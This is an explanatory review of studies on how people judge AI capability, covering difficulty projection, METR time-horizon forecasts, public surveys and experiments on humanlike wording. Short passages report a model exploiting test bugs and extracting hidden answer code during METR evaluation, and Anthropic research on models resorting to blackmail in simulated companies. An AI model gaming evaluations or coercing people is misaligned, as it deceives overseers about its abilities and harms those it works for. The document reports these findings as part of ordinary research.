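With the models' normal explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability that a model computes internally for its answer, which users don't normally see, was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out useful information that the models had about their own reliability.

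UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in Nature Machine Intelligence, reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' output. The study is limited evidence for that general claim because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who had seen chatbots do better on everyday questions would naturally have overestimated the models' accuracy on these.

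That objection doesn't apply to the effect of length, because participants saw the same questions with different explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase expressing the model's confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

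Participants did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates became noticeably more accurate. The researchers selected these responses from data they already had, so it is not yet known how people would react to a chatbot that always worded its answers this way. Knowing that an answer is doubtful gives people some protection, but participants' own answers to the questions did not improve.

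### Newer models and newer experiments

The models in all of these experiments are old, and newer models no longer make some of the same mistakes. The newer research bears on two separate questions: whether people still assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, and whether that assumption still misleads them.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

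More errors led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). But easy errors lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did.

Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, and they took the result as a sign that jagged performance does not put people off in this setting. But the result is weak evidence against human projection, because every participant saw the same ten diagrams. Those who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones, which would impress anyone who judges the tool as they would a person.

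In the worked example, the agent has a 41% chance of being strong if it fails the easy task and succeeds at the hard one, but a 32% chance if it succeeds at the easy task and fails the hard one. A person who projected could therefore have bid more after the easy errors. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors.

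Whether projection misleads people depends on how closely a model's errors follow human difficulty. ChatGPT 3.5 is an extreme case, because its errors on school mathematics hardly rose with human difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on tasks that included sums of up to 100 digits and anagrams of up to 20 letters. Over this much wider range, the models made more errors on tasks that people expected to be harder, but they still made errors at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

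Later studies have also found a partial match between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if tasks fall in the same order of difficulty for both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.47 between people's scores and GPT-5's across 19 combinations of task and language. *RIDE* (2025), which covered 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions, put the strength of the relationship at about 0.52 when comparing average accuracy at each level of difficulty.

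The match is weaker for individual questions. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, had access to 7,485 exam questions and real students' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, answered 98% to 99% of the questions correctly. On the text-only questions, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 in the first exam and 0.33 in the second.

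In the first exam, 128 of these questions were hard for students, meaning that no more than 30% of students answered correctly, and 93 were hard for the models, meaning that at least two leading models got them wrong. Only 12 questions were hard for both. That is about three times as many as would be expected by chance, so students' difficulties were some guide to the models'. But someone who used them to predict the models' errors would have failed to predict 81 of the 93 questions, and would have expected errors on 116 questions that at most one leading model missed.

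Word puzzles give more vivid examples of how people and models find different problems hard. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", which the models missed 98% of the time. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and models 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. There were 43 puzzles that nobody who tried them could solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 89% of the 200, so it must have solved at least 20 of those 43, even if it got every other puzzle right.

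As models improve, how hard people find a task may be becoming a worse guide to whether a model will get it right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday reasoning about causes and found that the people and models tended to make similar errors. The strongest models, which outperformed the people, resembled them less. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that training older models to follow instructions made their successes less closely related to how hard people found the tasks.

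### Projection as a starting guess

Dreyfuss and Raux deliberately avoid calling projection a bias. Most users know very little about how a given model works or what was in its training data, and they do know a lot about what people find hard. The researchers show that sensible reasoning from this position leads to their formula, with

λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_H²).

Here σ_s² measures how unreliable the person's own information about AI difficulty is, and σ_H² measures how much they expect AI difficulty to differ from human difficulty. If the two are equal, λ is 0.5. For a newcomer whose σ_s² is nine times σ_H², λ is 0.9. As the newcomer gains experience with the model, σ_s² falls and λ should fall with it.

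People could instead ignore human difficulty and learn how good a model is at each kind of task separately. This avoids the errors of projection but takes much longer, and people may give up on a useful tool before finding out what it is good for. With correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, human difficulty is of some use as a first guess about how current models will perform. It was almost no use for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, though participants could hardly have known that in advance.

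The guess becomes a mistake when people keep relying on it after better information is available. In the German medical exams, this information included whether a question had an image. Students got questions with images wrong only about 1.2 times as often as text-only ones. In the first exam, Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.7% of the text-only questions wrong and 17.5% of those with images. All three leading commercial models that Cirkel and colleagues tested made errors more often on questions with images than on the text-only questions that students found hardest.

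## Surveys of how people think chatbots work and what AI will be able to do

People are most likely to rely on human projection when they know little about how a system works. Surveys suggest that few people, even among frequent users, know much about how chatbots work. Results from other surveys, about how capable AI is now and when it will manage harder tasks, seem to conflict. The public expects much slower progress than forecasters do, yet about half of chatbot users already think the chatbot is smarter than they are.

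### What a chatbot does with a question

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and released the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, analyzes the answers. When asked what an AI system does in response to a prompt, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the answer the analysis treats as correct, that the system uses patterns it has learned to guess what words should come next. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer.

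Picking one of these four answers at random would be right 25% of the time, so a result of 28% is little evidence that even a quarter of the public knew. But people weren't simply guessing, since so many of them chose the database.

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Frequent users did better, however, on a question about how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% chose the best answer, that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules.

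The database answer is wrong about the language model itself. Training leaves a model with billions of numbers, which it uses to calculate how likely each possible next word is, and none of these numbers is a stored answer to a question. But respondents were probably thinking of a product such as ChatGPT, which by then could also search the web. If a user asks for last night's football scores, the system can send a query to a search engine and give the model text from the resulting pages to use in its reply. In that case the system has looked something up, although the model may still misreport what the search found.

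Many people use AI in ways that encourage this picture. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 264 users of Google's Gemini, 47% had seen an AI-generated answer above ordinary search results, and 39% had typed a question on Gemini's site or in its app. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% had used AI to look up the answer to a question, and 24% had used it to draft or proofread something.

The "correct" answer is also incomplete. A chatbot produces its reply piece by piece, but "guessing" suggests that it picks whatever usually comes next in human writing. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a successful result, such as code that passed its tests. The model still predicts one word after another, but it favours words that lead to a working solution. Someone who rejected "guessing" because they had seen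 a chatbot solve a difficult equation therefore had a reasonable objection.

It may matter more whether people know that a chatbot can produce a fluent but false answer. According to Punya Mishra's blog, 51% correctly identified this as the meaning of "hallucination" (49% of users and 52% of non-users), while 21% thought the term meant that AI creates images in its mind. Some of the 21% may have caught a chatbot inventing a fact without knowing what to call it, and some of the 51% may have guessed.

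The blog suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust those answers too much. That is plausible for questions of fact, but the same belief could make people underestimate AI's ability to solve new problems. For example, an AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture when no database contained a disproof. The survey questions on how chatbots work don't test for either effect.

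### What a time horizon measures

Forecasts about AI are easier to check when they concern a specific measurement. One of the best-known measurements is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

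METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where P is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the curve for a model gives 80% success at three hours and 50% at 15 hours. Then β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts 63% success on eight-hour tasks. That model would complete most eight-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be only three hours.

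The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes much faster. That person is new to the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a new hire's day than to an experienced employee's. Success also depends on more than a task's length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

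### Forecasts for eight-hour tasks

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the general public about these time horizons. The experts included AI scientists, economists and people from industry, and the superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions. The first two rows of the table show the median forecasts from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The third row shows the pace that these two forecasts together imply.

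| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Implied time for the horizon to double after 2026 | about 7 years | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 10 to 20 months |

The groups nearly agreed about 2026. The longest published 80% horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours, so the public expected it to double to three hours in about eight months. Going from three hours to eight takes only another 1.4 doublings, but the public's median date for eight hours was more than ten years later. The other groups' medians also imply a slowdown, though a much smaller one.

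These medians may not describe any one person's view, because the median respondent can differ from question to question. Respondents may also have found 2026 easier to predict because they could start from the current figure. Even so, the public's median for 2037 is hard to reconcile with the progress it expected within the year.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was only 18 minutes above the new result and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it, with more than seven months of the year left.

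Horizons have kept growing quickly since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The work-week figure is probably for a 50% success rate, so it doesn't directly answer the panel's question.

However, METR has found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have passed the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours within about three weeks of the May result, and would pass eight hours by October 2026. Even at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. All three groups' medians for 2026 are therefore very likely too low, and the public's date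 for eight-hour tasks is probably about ten years too late.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works on these measurements at METR, also underestimated the pace of progress, though by less than the public did. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March it had already risen from about five hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast felt "much too conservative". Her 80th percentile had been around 40 hours, roughly the work week that METR reported in November.

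### How far to trust the measurements

Time horizon estimates are imprecise, especially for the best models. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, although the doubling time barely changed.

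If the true 80% horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, it was about 80 minutes. At the recent pace, the horizon would still have reached eight hours in only about nine months. The May figure may also have been an underestimate, because in a March analysis METR (2026) expected noise in the task lengths to generally make its 80% horizons too short.

Cheating makes the results still harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as successes would have credited the model with work it hadn't done.

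A bigger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons on their employees' real tasks. Faisal reports estimates at 80% success of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. For the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

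Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could do, an objection that Naam also addresses. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees give a model are impossible or hopelessly vague, even a perfect model could not reach 80%. But other tests also find that models do worse on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR's staff found that no AI-designed evaluation was good enough for METR to use.

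These findings make the public's scepticism look more reasonable. Someone who reads "software tasks" and pictures a day's work at a real company, with unclear instructions and colleagues to consult, has reason to expect a later date than METR's chart suggests. But the panel's question was about METR's benchmark, and 2037 still looks far too late for that.

### Small changes in expected impact

The Forecasting Research Institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

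People who had foreseen the nine months of progress would have had no reason to revise their forecasts, so the steady answers don't show that the public ignored it. The question was also about AI's effect on society, and someone can decide that AI has become much better at programming without expecting it to matter more than electricity. The public's late date for eight-hour tasks is stronger evidence that it underestimates AI, because that date can be compared with METR's results.

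### The disputed "rapid progress" question

An earlier report from the same panel stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the institute had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030. titotal, a blogger on the same forum, then explained why the difference mattered.

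Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. On average they should expect

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

of the panel to choose "rapid". With the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would personally believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. The best answer also depended on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, which rewards giving the average of 36%. A rule based on absolute error would have rewarded 20%, the share expected in the more likely case.

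Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Many respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, though nobody can tell how many. For those who did, the original description was closer to what they meant than the corrected one.

The institute corrected the wording in its report but defended the question. It wanted forecasts that it could score in 2030, and the panel's vote would provide a definite result even if people still disagreed about whether progress had been rapid. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the error had no large effect, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepted that one flawed question did not discredit the whole report, and proposed asking for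 people's own probabilities alongside the questions that could be scored, so that readers would not have to guess what the experts believed.

Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, which might have led respondents to treat fast progress as normal. Rewording the report could not fix this problem, but an experiment with different scenarios could test for it.

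METR's results can settle the eight-hour question, so it doesn't have the voting problem. In the same 2026 survey, the institute did use a vote in its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This wording makes clear that the answer should be a probability, but the answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

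### Users who think chatbots are smarter than they are

Other surveys seem to show that people overestimate AI. In January 2025, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 500 US adults who used language models. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reports that 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought the models were a lot smarter. Another 18% thought the models were about as smart, and 19% thought the models were less smart.

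The question named no task, so it is hard to call users' belief that AI was smarter than them inflated. The models of early 2025 could answer questions on far more subjects than any individual could, and users who meant this were right. Only 39% of users thought that the model they used most could think and reason at least some of the time, so at least 10% of all users considered AI smarter than themselves without believing this. They may have meant that it knew more.

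In the same survey, 23% of users had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model, which is a clearer sign of misplaced trust. It shows that many users failed to spot a wrong answer when it mattered. It doesn't prove that they overestimated the model's general accuracy, since a person who correctly expects nine good answers out of ten will still sometimes act on the bad one.

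These results are compatible with the public's late forecast for when AI will be able to complete eight-hour software tasks. A person can think that a chatbot knows more history and medicine than they do and also doubt that it could work on a programming job for a day without losing track of the task. Those views reasonably reflect how uneven AI models' abilities are, even if the person underestimates how quickly the models are improving at programming. The surveys also differ in whether they compare AI with the respondent's own intelligence or with a skilled professional's work.

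In the Elon survey, 53% of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that language models would surpass human intelligence in the most important ways within a decade. Expecting that by 2035 seems at odds with the forecasting panel's view that AI would not reliably do eight-hour software tasks until 2037. However, "somewhat likely" might mean a 30% chance to one person and 70% to another. The Elon survey also covered only people who used language models, while the panel sampled the general public. A survey would have to ask the same people both questions to show whether they contradict themselves.

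### Karpathy's explanation

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, offered an explanation for why people disagree so much about what AI can do. In a post quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he described "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He argued that many people had tried a free version of ChatGPT the previous year and still judged AI by it. They laughed at videos of its voice mode fumbling questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Meanwhile, programmers who paid for the best coding agents were watching them complete work that would normally take days.

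Karpathy did not think that paying alone would close the gap. Recent progress was greatest in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Companies also had more to gain from improving these skills. A subscriber who mostly asked for advice or help with an email would therefore see much less change.

METR's results support the claim about old models. Horizons double every 3.6 months, so someone whose impression is a year old is picturing a model that can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the best current models can. At least in early 2025, 80% of users also used free versions, according to Rainie. Only 4% paid for a subscription themselves, and employers or others paid for most of the rest. The best models can still reach paying customers first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model in September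 2026, promised subscribers and business customers access within days but did not mention free users.

Some people who use free models are still impressed by AI, however, even if their experience may have misled them about day-long programming jobs. In Elon's survey, 49% of users thought AI was smarter than they were, but only 20% had a paid subscription. At least 29% of all users must therefore have held this view without having a subscription, which is at least 36% of the people using free versions.

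The explanation also can't cover people who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 51% of US adults don't use them, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Their beliefs must come from elsewhere, such as the news, other people or the AI answers that appear above search results. Some may have tried a free chatbot once and given up, which would fit Karpathy's account, but others have never tried one.

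Access to good models also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The AI experts on the forecasting panel presumably had more experience with the best models than the average superforecaster, yet they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years later than the superforecasters did. Following the published measurements may be more useful for this kind of prediction than using the models every day.

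Axios mentions a March 2026 finding by Anthropic that seems to support Karpathy's view. Experienced users of Anthropic's models attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. Experience may teach people what AI can do, but those who succeed early are also more likely to keep using it. Anthropic compared experienced with inexperienced users, so the finding can't show whether a better model would change anyone's mind.

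A survey could compare what free and paying users believe AI can do, but only about 100 people in Elon's sample had a paid subscription, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Programmers are also more likely to pay, and they might think more highly of AI even if they used the free version. A better test would give randomly chosen free users the best available model for a month and have half use it for technical projects and half for everyday questions. If Karpathy is right, the technical group should raise their estimates of what AI can do much more than the other group.

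### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

In 2025 the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it or more interested in using it. They found this pattern in data from several countries and in six further studies.

People with lower AI literacy tended to rate AI as less capable and less ethical, but they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. Their greater interest in using it therefore didn't come from thinking it was more capable. The link between lower literacy and greater interest weakened or reversed for tasks that didn't seem to need such qualities. Someone can underestimate AI and still be eager to use it, so a high rate of use is poor evidence that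 people hold inflated beliefs.

The explanation that AI seems magical is less certain than the link itself, because people who already like AI may be more willing to call it magical. It also fits poorly with the Searchlight survey, in which the most common mistake was to think of a chatbot as something as ordinary as a database. But a person can choose the database answer in a survey and still be amazed when a chatbot writes a poem about their dog.

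If the explanation is right, teaching people how AI works could make their beliefs more accurate and also reduce their enthusiasm. Axios describes a group of "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Axios does not estimate how many there are, but their example suggests that people who reject AI have not necessarily underestimated it.

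## Experiments that describe AI as humanlike, autonomous or sentient

The way companies and journalists describe AI may help make it seem magical to people who know little about it. Emily Bender is the linguist who criticised Lemoine's claim about LaMDA, and Nanna Inie studies how people work with technology. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they cite Tully, Longoni and Appel's finding and call for more accurate descriptions. They argue that humanlike language oversells AI, encourages misplaced trust and lets the people who build it escape responsibility.

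Several research groups have tested whether describing AI as humanlike, autonomous or sentient changes what people believe. Replacing humanlike words with plain ones made little measurable difference. Telling people that a system has feelings or goals of its own greatly changed their view of it, but had little consistent effect on the policies they supported.

### The case against humanlike language

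Bender and Inie object to words that credit a program with thought ("understand", "reasoning") and to verbs like "ask" and "tell". They also object to sentences such as "the model creates realistic video", which leave out the person using the model. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976, when he wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he ought to prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

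Other critics worry more about the law. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points to legislation in which AI tools "make" consequential decisions, although people choose the data, set the thresholds and decide what to do with the output. It adds that such language encourages the belief that AI is beyond human control. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the advocacy group EPIC, argue that this language lets big technology companies control the debate on regulation. An abstract by philosophers and AI researchers, which appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), calls terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" examples of "strategic polysemy". These words have a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one, and people in AI can benefit from both.

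Part of this criticism holds whether or not readers take humanlike wording literally. Brookings gives the example of a government contract for a system that can "see an apple". A contract that specifies the image conditions and the tolerable error rate is more useful.

Some AI developers think humanlike terms can be useful. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic concluded that reasoning about models as if they had emotions may sometimes be practical, even if they don't feel them as people do. Its experiments suggested, for instance, that teaching a model not to associate failing software tests with desperation could make it less likely to write hacky code. This gives engineers a reason to use the word "desperation", but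 it doesn't show how newspaper readers will understand it.

### Rewriting texts without the humanlike words

Bender and Inie had themselves helped run an early test of the claim about trust, and the results did not support it. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advice systems, and wrote a humanlike and a plain pitch for each product. Their 954 participants saw one product in each pair with its humanlike pitch and the other with its plain one, and chose which they would trust more or expect to give better output. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product with the humanlike pitch.

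In the first of two studies by Inie and colleagues, the humanlike pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants described the products as thinking. About 57% of the time, people trusted these versions more. The researchers concluded that particular combinations of product and wording mattered more than humanlike language in general.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a wider range of beliefs with longer texts. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products) and edited each into two versions with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

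The participants were US adults without a background in computer science. They answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 718 remained in these four groups. Another 97 read a text about the dangers of AI, bringing the total to 815.

The questions covered five topics and produced 13 outcomes. To measure the strength of the evidence, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the table, a Bayes factor of 8 means the results were eight times as likely if humanlike wording had no effect as if it had an effect of a plausible size. Someone who started with even odds should then be 8/9, or 89%, confident that there was no effect. The researchers treated Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

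| Topic | Both technologies | Language models only |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for harm (3 outcomes) | 6.4 to 7.3 | 2.6 to 4.9 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Whether AI will replace human workers (7 outcomes) | 1.8 to 9.2 | 0.6 to 6.7 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Whether AI is good or bad for society | 8.2 | 6.6 |

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The responsibility questions are the most direct test of the critics' claim about accountability. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how much they were to blame for incidents such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. If humanlike language shifts blame from companies to their products, people who had read it should have ranked the AI higher and the developer lower. The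 Bayes factors favoured no effect on either ranking, at 7.3 for the AI and 6.4 for the developer.

For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 outcomes. One of the other results slightly supported the critics. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought that AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years rose from 30% to 34% after they read the humanlike text, and barely changed after they read the plain one. This result is relevant here because it concerns a belief about AI's capabilities, but with 13 outcomes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

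The result also depends on how large an effect the analysis assumes. Hou and colleagues assumed that if wording mattered, it would typically shift opinions by about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they repeated the analysis with half that figure, the number of outcomes favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The data are therefore good evidence against effects of around half a point, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

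The precision also varies by question. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to +0.13 points for the effect of humanlike wording on whether people think AI is good for society, so any immediate effect is small. The interval for worry about losing control of language models is about −0.03 to +0.28, so humanlike wording could have increased that worry by as much as a quarter of a point.

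The text's topic mattered more than its wording. All four groups were similarly worried about losing control at the start. Agreement with the statements fell in every group, partly because the statements shown after the reading were more extreme. It fell by 0.37 points less among people who had read about language models than among those who had read about recommendation systems. The corresponding difference between humanlike and plain wording was 0.03 points.

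### The text about dangers

A session that takes 38 minutes on average may be too short to change anyone's opinion of AI much. To test this possibility, Hou and colleagues gave the fifth group excerpts on the risks of AI. These came from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's research on models that resorted to blackmail in simulated companies.

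This text lowered readers' rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. An effect of 0.40 is far outside the interval for humanlike wording, so the method would have detected an effect that large from humanlike wording.

The before-and-after comparison for loss of control was inconclusive, probably because the statements used after the reading were more extreme. For example, one statement before the reading was that people may come to rely too much on AI, while one afterwards was that people may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read about the dangers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups, so the text about the dangers probably made its readers more worried than they would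 otherwise have been.

The researchers left the wording of the danger excerpts unchanged, so their humanlike language may have contributed to the effect. It is hard to report that a model threatened an executive without using a humanlike verb. Participants also used more humanlike phrases when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is below their own threshold of 3, and the conversation was different from the first.

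### Videos that present a chatbot as a companion

Much public talk about AI makes claims about what AI is. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested messages of this kind in November 2024. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same introduction, narrator and explanation of how the models learn.

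Participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups combined. Ratings were higher for cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 compared with 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 compared with 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had also inferred capacities that the video didn't mention.

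Even after watching the companion video, participants on average rated emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale. It is unclear how much of the rise in cognitive ratings was a mistake, since the cognitive capacities included "doing computations", which computers do.

Believing that AI had more of a mind didn't lead people to trust it more. Trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. Compared with seeing no video, the tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. Companies that want customers to trust a product may do better to explain what it is for than to present it as a friend.

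In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions after reading responses from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. They chose Theta's answer 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

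Some of Theta's responses contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. Participants who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of these responses, against 62% across all groups. The researchers suggest that thinking of a chatbot as a machine might keep people vigilant. But in this experiment contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones, so distrusting them was sensible but would not by itself have improved anyone's score.

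### An assistant with its own goals or feelings

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 US adults read a list of facts and a short example about an invented AI assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked these abilities.

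The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some participants read about a Corion with both qualities and others about a Corion with neither. Participants then rated Corion's mind, how harmful AI in general might be, and their support for bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans.

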